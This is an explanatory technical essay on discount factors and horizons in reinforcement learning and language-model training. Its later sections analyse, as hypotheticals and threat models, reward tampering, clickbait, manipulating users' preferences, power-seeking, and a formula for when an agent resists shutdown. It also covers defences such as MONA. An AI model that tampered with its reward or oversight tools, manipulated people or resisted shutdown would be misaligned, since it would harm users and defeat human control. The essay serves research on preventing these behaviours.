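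Bootstrapping depends on good value estimates for states near and beyond the time limit. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that short episodes still cover enough of the environment.

### How to tell which role γ plays

A designer can test whether γ is part of the objective or part of the algorithm by training with different values, using enough data and optimisation that neither limits the result. If the preferred policy changes, γ is part of the objective; otherwise, it is only a tuning parameter over that range. In the two-loop task, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 switches the agent to the late loop, and raising it further to 0.99 leaves the policy the same.

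Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss from training on discounted return when the goal is total return. Part of their bound vanishes as value estimates become accurate, but a part proportional to 1−γ remains. In a version of their example, an agent pays 1 to move from one state to another, where it can pay 1 to finish or collect 0.9 for going back. Each lap loses 0.1, so circling forever is disastrous for total return. At γ = 0.9, however, circling is worth −1 and finishing is worth −1.9, and no amount of data changes that ranking. At γ = 0.99, finishing is better, at about −2.0 against −5.5. (Yin and colleagues conclude that raising γ can fail to help, but their original example sets the reward for going back equal to γ, so the reward function changes too.)

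With neural networks it is hard to know whether there was enough data and optimisation, so two discounts may produce different policies only because one run failed. Scoring each policy under both discounts helps to distinguish a failed run from a difference in objectives. In the two-loop task, the early loop scores higher at γ = 0.8 and the late loop at γ = 0.99. Each policy is better under its own discount, so the two values define different objectives. If one policy had scored higher under both, the other run would have failed to find the best policy for its own discount. The corrected version of PPO failed in this way in the 8 cases where ordinary PPO beat it, because the two were compared on the discounted return that the corrected version was built to maximise.

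If no change appears at the values of γ tried, the best policy may still change at a value much closer to 1, as it does in the 21-state lottery.

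## Discounting in the training of language models

For a language model, the choice of what counts as a step can matter more than the value of γ.

### Tokens, turns and whole runs

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a collection of training environments for language-model agents, describes three ways to define an action: a single token, a full response, or the whole interaction. Suppose an agent takes 20 turns, writes 300 tokens on each, and gets one reward at the end. With γ = 0.99, the three definitions give very different weights to that reward:

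| One step is | Steps in the run | Weight of the final reward at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| a token | 6,000 | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| a turn | 20 | 0.83 |
| the whole run | 1 | 1 |

To discount tokens at the same rate as the second row, an engineer would need a γ of about 0.99997.

Most projects avoid the problem by setting γ to 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, that a response has a finite length. The horizon is then the length of the run, which ends when the model stops or reaches a limit on tokens or turns. If the run is a single response, nothing later in the conversation counts, so the horizon is short even at γ = 1.

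Some direct evidence supports γ = 1 when steps are tokens. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a small model on TextWorld, a text adventure whose shortest solution took four commands. With all other settings equal, the model won 78% of test games at γ = 1 and 66% at γ = 0.99. This is only one comparison on 100 games, but the result is plausible because γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 tokens, which is short for a game that lasts several turns.

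### Why GRPO leaves little room for γ

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm for training language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets one score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58.

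GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a successful run includes a wasted detour on turn 3 and the decisive action on turn 9, it reinforces both equally. Discounting by turn would require a separate return for each turn. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that applying GRPO to whole interactions fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly.

In principle, GRPO could compare several continuations from every turn, but the number of runs would grow exponentially. With eight continuations per turn, five turns would need 8⁵ = 32,768 runs. Liu and colleagues instead calculate each turn's discounted return and normalise it against all the turns in the training batch. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes another option, training a value function that gives each turn its own advantage. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, finds that training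 is moving towards such step-level credit as tasks get longer. With these methods, the choice of γ affects training again.

GRPO can still discount a response as a whole by giving longer responses lower scores, so the argument that GRPO is incompatible with an incentive for speed is overstated.

### Discounting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reinforcement learning can make this text longer. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, shorten it by giving a response the score

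γᴷ × correctness + formatting score,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens and correctness is 1 or 0. The discount doesn't apply to the final answer or the formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Their theory expands the expected discounted correctness around γ = 1. Let p be the chance of a correct answer and L the average length of a correct response. The expected value is

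p · [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)] + error.

If H is the maximum length, the error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)². For the GSM8K limit of 786 tokens, this bound is 0.003 at γ = 0.9999 but 0.31 at γ = 0.999, so the expansion is reliable only when γ is very close to 1.

When γ is close enough to 1, the discounted objective ranks policies by accuracy and uses length only to break ties, as in Veinott's series of criteria. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, in any finite set of policies, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses.

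A discount factor very close to 1 can still favor a shorter, less accurate policy. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with 200 reasoning tokens, and another is right 89% of the time with 150. The more accurate policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.99978, an effective horizon of roughly 4,500 tokens. As a rule of thumb, saving tokens equal to 1% of the effective horizon offsets a 1% relative loss in accuracy.

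The theorem doesn't guarantee that responses will get shorter. If the most accurate policy needs every token, the Blackwell-optimal policy keeps them all. How much text a model can lose is an empirical question, which Ayoub and colleagues tested by training models with GRPO, with and without the discount:

| Test | Model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
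| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

These figures are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each. Two larger models, tested on four harder sets of problems, wrote responses that were 14% to 43% shorter. Their accuracy fell slightly on one set, OLYMPIAD, and rose on the other three. The biggest gains, about 10 points, came on AMC 2023. That set of contest problems is small, so the gains are weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning.

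Among the discounted runs that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy, Ayoub and colleagues reported the one with the shortest responses. They also gave discounted models more attempts where needed, so that both versions trained on a similar number of tokens. The results show that a γ chosen this way can shorten responses by about a fifth without lowering accuracy, but not that an arbitrary γ below 1 would preserve accuracy.

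A flat penalty per token has a similar effect on correct responses, and Ayoub and colleagues treat the two as equivalent when the penalty is small. But the two methods differ on wrong answers. A wrong answer scores zero for correctness at any length under γᴷ, so a struggling model loses nothing by thinking longer, whereas with a flat penalty it would do better to give up early.

### When γ is too low

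At γ = 0.99, a correct answer after 218 reasoning tokens is worth 0.11. A model that is right 91% of the time at that length would average about 0.10, less than a model that answers immediately and is right 12.5% of the time. Ayoub and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off when they varied γ for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy.

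They also warn of a collapse during training, in which the model learns to stop early and forgets how to reason. To prevent it, they penalise large departures from a recent copy of the model and update that copy periodically.

GRPO's normalisation may add to the pressure to be brief. Suppose a group consists of two correct responses, with 200 and 240 reasoning tokens. At γ = 0.9999 their scores are 0.980 and 0.976. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for one correct and one incorrect response. A γ of 0.999 gives the same advantages. When every response in a group is correct, raising γ towards 1 therefore does little to weaken the pressure to be brief, even though the expansion suggests it should.

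### Discounting by turn

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of γ in a guessing game. The agent has to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which means guessing the middle of the remaining range each time, and it never takes more than six turns. An agent that counts up from 1 also finds the number, but takes about 25 guesses on average.

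Without a discount, a win is worth the same on turn 5 as on turn 25, if the turn limit allows both. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.66 at the start if it arrives on turn 5 and 0.08 if it arrives on turn 25. In the experiment, with lower values of γ, the agent took fewer turns and moved towards binary search. Liu and colleagues note that earlier projects using GRPO got efficient behaviour by tuning the maximum number of turns instead.

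*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2026) found the opposite effect on longer tasks. The experiments used AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps to carry out requests such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. Automatic checks determine whether the task is complete. ProCredit reruns these checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that pass, so each turn has its own return, which γ can affect.

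Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion from 68.5% to 71.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 68.2% to 78.2% at 9 billion and from 65.1% to 78.7% at 35 billion. Ordinary GRPO, which ignores partial progress, reached 66.3%, 72.8% and 75.0%, so at γ = 0.95 the two larger models did worse than they would have without progress rewards. Each figure averages three runs, and the 3-point gap for the smallest model is close to the variation between runs. A second algorithm using the same progress rewards gained about 0, 6 and 17 points from the same change in γ.

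Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a "length tax". If an agent inserts a turn that changes nothing, every later reward arrives one step later. The return of each earlier turn then loses a fraction 1−γ of those rewards' value, or 5% at γ = 0.95. A useful turn incurs the same discount. Suppose checking a file raises the chance of success from 60% to 62%. Discounting the 62% by one more turn gives 0.95 × 62% = 58.9%, so the discounted return is higher if the agent skips the check.

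The tax showed up in the training data. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit about 92% to 94% of the time. When Ma and colleagues recalculated credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened only 5% to 16% of the time. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the effect on test tasks was:

| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 |
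|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 16.4 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 18.0 | 21.5 | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 24.1 | 31.2 | 9.8% | 19.4% |

Success on easy tasks fell by less than 1 point for the smallest model but by almost 7 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, so Ma and colleagues' claim that it barely changed doesn't hold for the larger model.

One compromise is to apply the discount only when every attempt at a task succeeds, since the model can evidently solve that task already. This did not harm the smallest model but lowered the scores of the two larger ones by more than 4 points each. Shortening the models' work on tasks they could solve seems to have affected their work on other tasks.

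### Why the results differ

A discount favours shorter runs, so its effect depends on how much of a run is unnecessary. The maths models were writing unnecessary text, and in the guessing game the quickest strategy is also the best. Hard AppWorld tasks took about 31 turns without a discount, while γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 turns. At the first turn, success at the end of a 31-turn run is discounted to only 0.21 of its value.

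The studies also chose γ differently. Ayoub and colleagues searched for a value that preserved accuracy, while Ma and colleagues compared 1 with only 0.95, the default of an earlier method. Ma and colleagues' results are strong evidence against γ = 0.95 for tasks as long as AppWorld's, but weaker evidence that every γ below 1 is harmful. A value such as 0.995 might have saved some turns on AppWorld with little loss of performance.

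The penalty on length may not explain the whole loss either. A rough test is to score both 9-billion-parameter models at γ = 0.95, using their average turns and success rates. The discounted model scores higher on easy tasks (0.45 against 0.43), about the same on medium ones, and lower on hard ones (0.03 against 0.04), so it seems to have done worse on hard tasks even by the discounted standard. This may be partly because a single network learned from the easier tasks to be brief in general. ProCredit at γ = 0.95 also mixes two objectives, because it compares whole attempts by their undiscounted scores and discounts only the credit within them.

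When runs are very short, γ makes little difference. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve maths problems with code in at most three turns. Average accuracy on two tests was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1. They conclude that 0.9 is best, but the evidence is weak. The figures for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run that also lacked another part of the method, extra partial rewards for failed attempts. Without those rewards, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%.

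A discount can also apply between attempts at a task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent tries the same task several times, and γ determines how much credit an early attempt gets for success in a later one. A higher value encourages exploration, because a failed attempt can still earn credit for what the agent learns from it. Intermediate values of about 0.6 worked best in a box-pushing puzzle and a shopping task.

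### Length limits at γ = 1

With γ = 1, limits on tokens and turns set the horizon, and several 2026 papers on training agents study these limits. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains agents for long web searches and varies the context budget, which limits how much text a run can contain. Cutting the budget from 128K to 64K tokens reduced the share of runs with a valid answer from 99.9% to 67.0%. During training with the smaller budget, agents kept hitting the limit, then gave much shorter responses and used their tools much less. A hard limit can therefore discourage long searches, as a discount can.

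Wang and Ammanabrolu found that agents do better when the step limit is well above the length of the shortest solution. In the four-command TextWorld games, raising the limit from 6 steps to 16 increased the success rate from 55% to 88%. On software-repair tasks, success rose from 3% to 22% when the limit rose from 10 tool calls to 40, though the token limit also doubled. *From Player to Master* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that keep notes between rounds of a game. Training on five-turn runs gave better results than training on two-turn runs, and the gap widened as play continued.

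A long limit can waste turns early in training. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that work with both images and text. It starts with a low limit on tool calls and raises it to 75 turns as the agent improves. Under a fixed 75-turn limit, early runs often continued for many turns after the agent had strayed from the right line of research.

Longer training horizons can also make an agent continue for too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained with horizons from 4K to 16K. The 16K model was the most persistent at recovering from errors, but on simple tasks it sometimes wrote a working script and then broke it while fixing a minor formatting issue. On one text-editing task, the 16K model's runs were almost twice as long as the 8K model's, and it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8. Eight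 attempts are too few to establish that the success rates differ, but the failed runs show how the extra persistence did harm.

An agent's runs can be long because of a fault that a length penalty would not fix. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to summarise an agent's full history failed because of a configuration error. The agents forgot what they had done and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

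## When a longer horizon makes delayed exploits pay

A horizon long enough for an agent to finish a 30-turn task also lets training reinforce exploits that take many steps to produce reward. Whether an exploit is advantageous depends on the discount factor, the number of steps left and the optimality criterion.

### Tampering under each criterion

Suppose a robot packs boxes, and its reward comes from a counter on the packing line. Honest work earns 1 per step. The robot could instead spend 10 steps rewiring the counter, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn 1.5 per step for as long as the task runs.

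With a discount factor γ, honest work is worth 1/(1−γ) and tampering is worth 1.5γ¹⁰/(1−γ). Tampering is worth more when γ¹⁰ exceeds 2/3, which requires a γ above about 0.960, or an effective horizon longer than about 25 steps. Without discounting, a robot with N steps left earns N by working honestly or 1.5(N − 10) by tampering, so tampering earns more if more than 30 steps remain.

| Criterion | Honest work | Tampering | Better choice |
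|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 5.2 | honest |
| γ = 0.95 | 20 | 18.0 | honest |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 135.7 | tamper |
| No discount, 20 steps left | 20 | 15 | honest |
| No discount, 50 steps left | 50 | 60 | tamper |
| Average reward | 1 | 1.5 | tamper |

An average-reward agent always tampers, because the 10 lost steps don't affect a long-run average. A Blackwell-optimal agent also always tampers, because tampering is the best policy for every γ above 0.960. In a 1,000-step episode with no discount, tampering is worth starting at any point in the first 970 steps.

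If an exploit takes k steps to set up and then multiplies the reward by m, a discounted agent tampers when γ exceeds m^(−1/k), or equivalently when its effective horizon exceeds roughly k/ln m. An undiscounted agent tampers when more than mk/(m−1) steps remain.

| Set-up steps | Reward afterwards | Effective horizon needed | Steps left needed, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 105 | 110 |
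| 10 | 1.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 9.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

A more capable robot might rewire the counter in 3 steps instead of 10. That would lower the threshold from 25 steps to about 8, so a horizon short enough to make tampering unprofitable for one model may be too long for its successor.

The threshold also falls once the work is partly done. At γ = 0.95, a ten-step rewiring job is not worth starting. But if the robot finds the counter partly dismantled, with seven steps left, finishing the job is worth about 5% more than honest work.

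If training credits an action with only the next 10 steps of reward, the first step of the set-up gets no credit for the extra reward, however large that reward is. A discount of γ = 0.9 also has a nominal horizon of 10 steps, but it would still favour tampering if the reward afterwards were 3 per step.

### Clickbait and the opposite threshold

Some exploits pay immediately and cost something later. Suppose a recommender system can show a clickbait headline that raises its reward by 0.2 now. The user then trusts the recommendations less, which lowers the reward by 0.05 on every later step. The headline adds

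0.2 − 0.05γ/(1−γ)

to the discounted return. This is positive only when γ is below 0.8, or when the effective horizon is shorter than 5 steps. At γ = 0.99 the headline loses 4.75. An average-reward or Blackwell-optimal agent would never show it.

Without a discount, the clickbait headline increases total reward only when fewer than four steps follow it. A system trained on long undiscounted episodes would therefore show clickbait only in the last four steps of an episode.

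At discount factors between 0.8 and 0.960, neither clickbait nor the ten-step tampering plan is worthwhile for the agent. A designer who knew both thresholds could choose γ = 0.9. But the thresholds depend on the rewards gained and lost through exploits that the designer may not have thought of. There may also be no safe range. If clickbait reduced reward by only 0.005 per later step, it would be worthwhile at every γ below about 0.976, so every discount factor would make at least one of the two exploits worthwhile.

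### Influence on people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in which the system can change the person who scores it. The paper extends the Markov decision process by giving the person a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in.

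In the paper's main example, a system can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and scores the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, its best policy is to convert him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

Earlier researchers had disagreed about how the horizon affects such incentives. Some recommended short horizons, some had found harmful influence at a horizon of one step, and one had suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

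- **More kinds of influence become possible.** If changing someone's mind takes N steps, a system trained over fewer than N steps can't carry out the plan during training, so it can't learn it there.
- **Influence has more time to repay its cost.** Bob can be converted in one step, but the conversion needs later steps to make up for his initial objection.
- **Long-term costs become visible.** Clickbait looks good over one step and bad over many, because the loss of trust comes later.

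The first two effects make long horizons riskier, and the third makes them safer. A single kind of influence can have any combination of the three.

Their theorem concerns the second effect. It applies under these conditions:

1. The decision process is finite and deterministic.
2. The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first. The second replaces it only if the system takes a certain action in a state it can reach.
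3. The change is permanent.
4. The system maximises the sum of the person's scores, each given at the time.
5. After the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average than any policy that leaves the person unchanged.

If these conditions hold, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. As in the tampering example, influence loses a limited amount of reward but brings a lasting gain per step, so the total gain exceeds the loss after enough steps. Rewiring the counter forgoes 1.5 per step for 10 steps, or 15 in total, and gains 0.5 per step, which gives the break-even point of 30 steps.

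Influence that meets the theorem's five conditions isn't necessarily bad. A tutoring system that leads a pupil to enjoy mathematics could meet all five. Real preferences also shift at random and can change back, so the theorem covers a simplified case. But the comparison between a one-time loss and a lasting gain seems likely to matter in messier settings too.

### Why testing a few horizons is not enough

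An incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Over 5 steps, influence earns 4 and doing nothing earns 5. Over 6 steps, the totals are 10 and 6. Influence stays ahead up to 15 steps but falls behind at 16, where it earns 15 and doing nothing earns 16.

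A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 16 would find no problem at either, although influence yields a higher return at every horizon in between. In a more contrived example, the best choice changes every time the horizon grows by one step.

Replacing the cut-off with a discount changes the result again. In the example with falling rewards, influence has a lower discounted value than doing nothing at every γ, because the large losses far in the future always keep some weight. The gap is smallest at a γ of about 0.80, where it is still about 7. Testing different discount factors would therefore be a poor way to predict what an agent trained on ten-step episodes will do.

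"Horizon" can also mean either the length of an episode, so that the agent has fewer steps left as it goes along, or the depth to which an agent plans before each action, so that the end stays the same distance away. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example much like the Last Moment problem, in which an agent can stay for a steady reward or leave for a larger immediate reward and earn nothing afterward. With an episode of fixed length, the agent again leaves on the last step. If it replans at every step and looks at least two steps ahead, it always intends to leave on the last step of its plan but never reaches that step.

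A planning depth between 5 and 30 steps would prevent both the clickbait and the ten-step tampering plan, but no episode length would, because every episode has a last few steps.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon can't be guaranteed to remove all incentives to influence people. Their small examples with invented numbers are enough to rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often the problem would arise in practice. A designer worried about one known exploit may still be able to choose a horizon at which that exploit doesn't increase the agent's return.

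They also compared eight candidates for a better objective. One scores everything by the person's initial preferences. This seems to remove any reason to change them, but it also rewards keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when training starts. Another allows only policies that every version of the person prefers to having no system at all. In several of their examples, including Bob's, the only such policy is to do nothing.

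### Evidence from recommender systems

YouTube provides some field evidence for the effect on long-term downsides. The company explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test of the idea succeeded, citing a 2019 talk by M. Chen about reinforcement learning at YouTube.

This supports the claim that a longer horizon can remove an exploit whose downsides come later, but it doesn't show whether the longer horizon introduced other exploits. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops using clickbait when its horizon grows, then learns to form addictive habits in users, which takes longer. An engagement test could succeed because users trust the recommendations more or because they find it harder to stop, and the result wouldn't show which. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether deployed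 recommenders find harmful long-term strategies.

Farquhar and colleagues expect reward hacking by language-model agents to become more sophisticated as training horizons grow. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to tamper with the tools used to oversee it, more sequences of actions to choose from, and more ways to reach situations that people don't know how to judge. Longer horizons may therefore create more exploits, as well as affect whether a known exploit is worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues argue for these effects without measuring them, and their experiment on horizon length uses a small grid world.

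### Control incentives

Unlike the calculations above, a causal influence diagram requires only the structure of the task, not the amount of reward each exploit loses and gains. It is a graph with a node for each decision, each uncertain variable and each reward, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. On the packing line, arrows run from the robot's action to the state of the counter, and from the counter to every later reward.

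Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram with a single decision, this is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to a reward the agent is maximising.

The definition of an incentive took several attempts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) discusses an older measure, the most a decision maker should pay a wizard to set a variable to its best value. A farmer might pay a lot for rain, but this doesn't help predict the farmer's actions, because none of them can produce rain. The 2019 paper therefore limited incentives to variables the agent can influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*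 (2020) found that the earlier definition still included events the agent could not feasibly bring about, and revised it.

The arrows in the diagram must show what causes what. *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, but only one shows the control incentive. A designer therefore can't rely on statistics alone to draw the right diagram.

A diagram shows clearly how a discount differs from a cut-off. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.01 makes later rewards less important but leaves every arrow in place, so the control incentives stay the same. Setting γ to 0, or crediting each action only with its immediate reward, removes later rewards from the objective and breaks the paths that lead to them. (Farquhar and colleagues use this fact to prove a theorem about their short-horizon method.)

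But an agent with a control incentive won't necessarily act on it. At γ = 0.9, the packing robot has a control incentive over the counter, because it would earn more if it could set the counter directly. It still works honestly, because the only way it can change the counter takes 10 steps. No cut-off removes the incentive behind clickbait, because the user's click affects the immediate reward.

### Keeping options open

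Tampering depends on a particular flaw in the reward. A broader concern is that far-sighted agents with very different goals would all try to keep their options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal theory of this tendency. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

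POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest to an amount per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state has power 1/2 because it offers only one future. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Neither figure depends on γ.

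The power of other states does depend on γ. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave at once. The power of the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 near γ = 0 to 0.58 near γ = 1. For a short-sighted agent, only the next reward matters, so visiting the neighbour once is as good as staying there. A far-sighted agent can collect the neighbour's reward at most every other step.

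The discount factor also affects how often keeping options open is the best choice. Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down at once and walking down a ten-step corridor to 100 rooms, where it picks one and stays. Rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the corridor is the better choice is

(1 − γ¹⁰)/2 + γ¹⁰ × 100/101

because the corridor's states have an average reward of 1/2 and the best of the 100 rooms has an average reward of 100/101.

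| γ | Chance that the corridor is better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 94% |
| Close to 1 | 99% |

At γ = 0.5, the rooms are too far away to matter, so roughly half of these random goals favour staying active. At γ = 0.99, almost all of them do.

The theorems by Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, rather than assuming random rewards of this kind. In these theorems, "most" reward functions means that at least as many of these reassignments favour one action as favour the other.

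One theorem holds for every γ but requires a strict symmetry. The futures available after one action must include a step-for-step copy of the futures available after the other, with only the states renamed. The corridor example doesn't qualify, because the agent reaches the shutdown state immediately and the rooms only after ten steps. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

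Their main result about shutdown is for average reward, where only the states the agent ends up in matter and delays along the way have no effect. Shutdown is one possible ending, and an active agent usually has many others, so most ways of reassigning reward among states favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even if they look nothing like the game's normal score.

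The result extends only partly to discounted agents. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to more power under average reward also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the link between power and optimal actions near γ = 1 to future work. They also conjecture that optimal policies at such discount factors tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

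The action that leads to more power is also not always the one most likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, the first of two actions leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is usually a detour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that short-sighted optimal policies might tend to gather short-term power, and Blackwell-optimal policies long-term power. A short horizon may therefore change the kind of power an agent seeks without removing the tendency to seek it.

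### When resisting shutdown pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula for a simple case. An agent earns r per step, and people shut it down with probability p on each step. It can instead spend one step, at a cost of C, making shutdown impossible. Resisting is better when

γr/(1−γ) − C > r/(1 − γ(1−p)).

With r = 1 and p = 1%, an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up as much as about 49 units of reward (C) to resist shutdown. At γ = 0.95 it would give up only about 2, and at γ = 0.9 it would not resist even if C were 0, because the step spent resisting earns nothing. When C is 0, the agent resists only if γ is above 1/(1+√p), which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps, or 11 steps when p is 1%. An average-reward agent would resist at any finite C and any positive p, since shutdown would eventually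 reduce its reward to 0 per step.

The formula shows how strongly γ can affect the incentive, but the model makes resistance easy by assuming that the attempt always succeeds, the risk of shutdown is constant, and the agent's goal gives no weight to human control. A chance of failure or a penalty on resisting would raise the threshold.

### How much the power-seeking results predict

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes three criticisms of the argument that uses the theorems by Turner and colleagues to predict a catastrophe. The first is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and an agent could seek power in the formal sense because it wants to benefit people.

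Second, the counting argument gives strange results when designers change the environment. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would mean designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland's states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

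Third, Thorstad argues that reassigning an agent's rewards reveals little about how that agent will behave. For example, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her didn't avoid the opposite preference by luck alone. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't make harm more likely.

The third criticism seems the most serious for trained systems, since training doesn't pick a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but may struggle to find one that avoids harmful power-seeking. Their theorems are better evidence about what happens when nobody has shaped the goal than about a system whose designers have tried to shape it.

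The theorems also assume an optimal policy in a finite, fully observed environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Tadepalli, relaxes these assumptions. It shows that a similar tendency can arise in many non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing a parameter such as the reward function can redirect them towards different outcomes.

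In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. The thresholds for tampering and clickbait call for similar caution. They identify the best policy for a given objective, but a trained network may follow a different policy, and it may look further ahead than its training horizon.

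Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that power is useful for many goals. He thinks it contains an important truth and will predict behaviour better if future agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Such opportunities would also weaken the protection of a short horizon, because a larger reward takes less time to make up for what the agent gave up to reach it. If rewiring the counter raised the packing robot's reward to 10 per step instead of 1.5, the ten-step plan would become worthwhile at an effective horizon of about 5 steps instead of 25.

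## Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

If each action were credited only with its own reward, the packing robot would not learn to rewire its counter, but it also would not learn to fetch more boxes before the stack runs out. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the short horizon but adds an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later to the agent's immediate reward. The overseer may be a person or another model.

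Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where nobody would notice the behaviour. The overseer doesn't have to recognise a hack, as long as the steps that set it up look no more useful than ordinary work.

### From the ordinary objective to MONA

Ordinary RL credits the action taken at step i with every reward up to the last step, T:

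r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i) r_T

Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, which is the same as setting γ to 0. MONA keeps that term and adds an approval:

rᴵ_i + rᴬ_i

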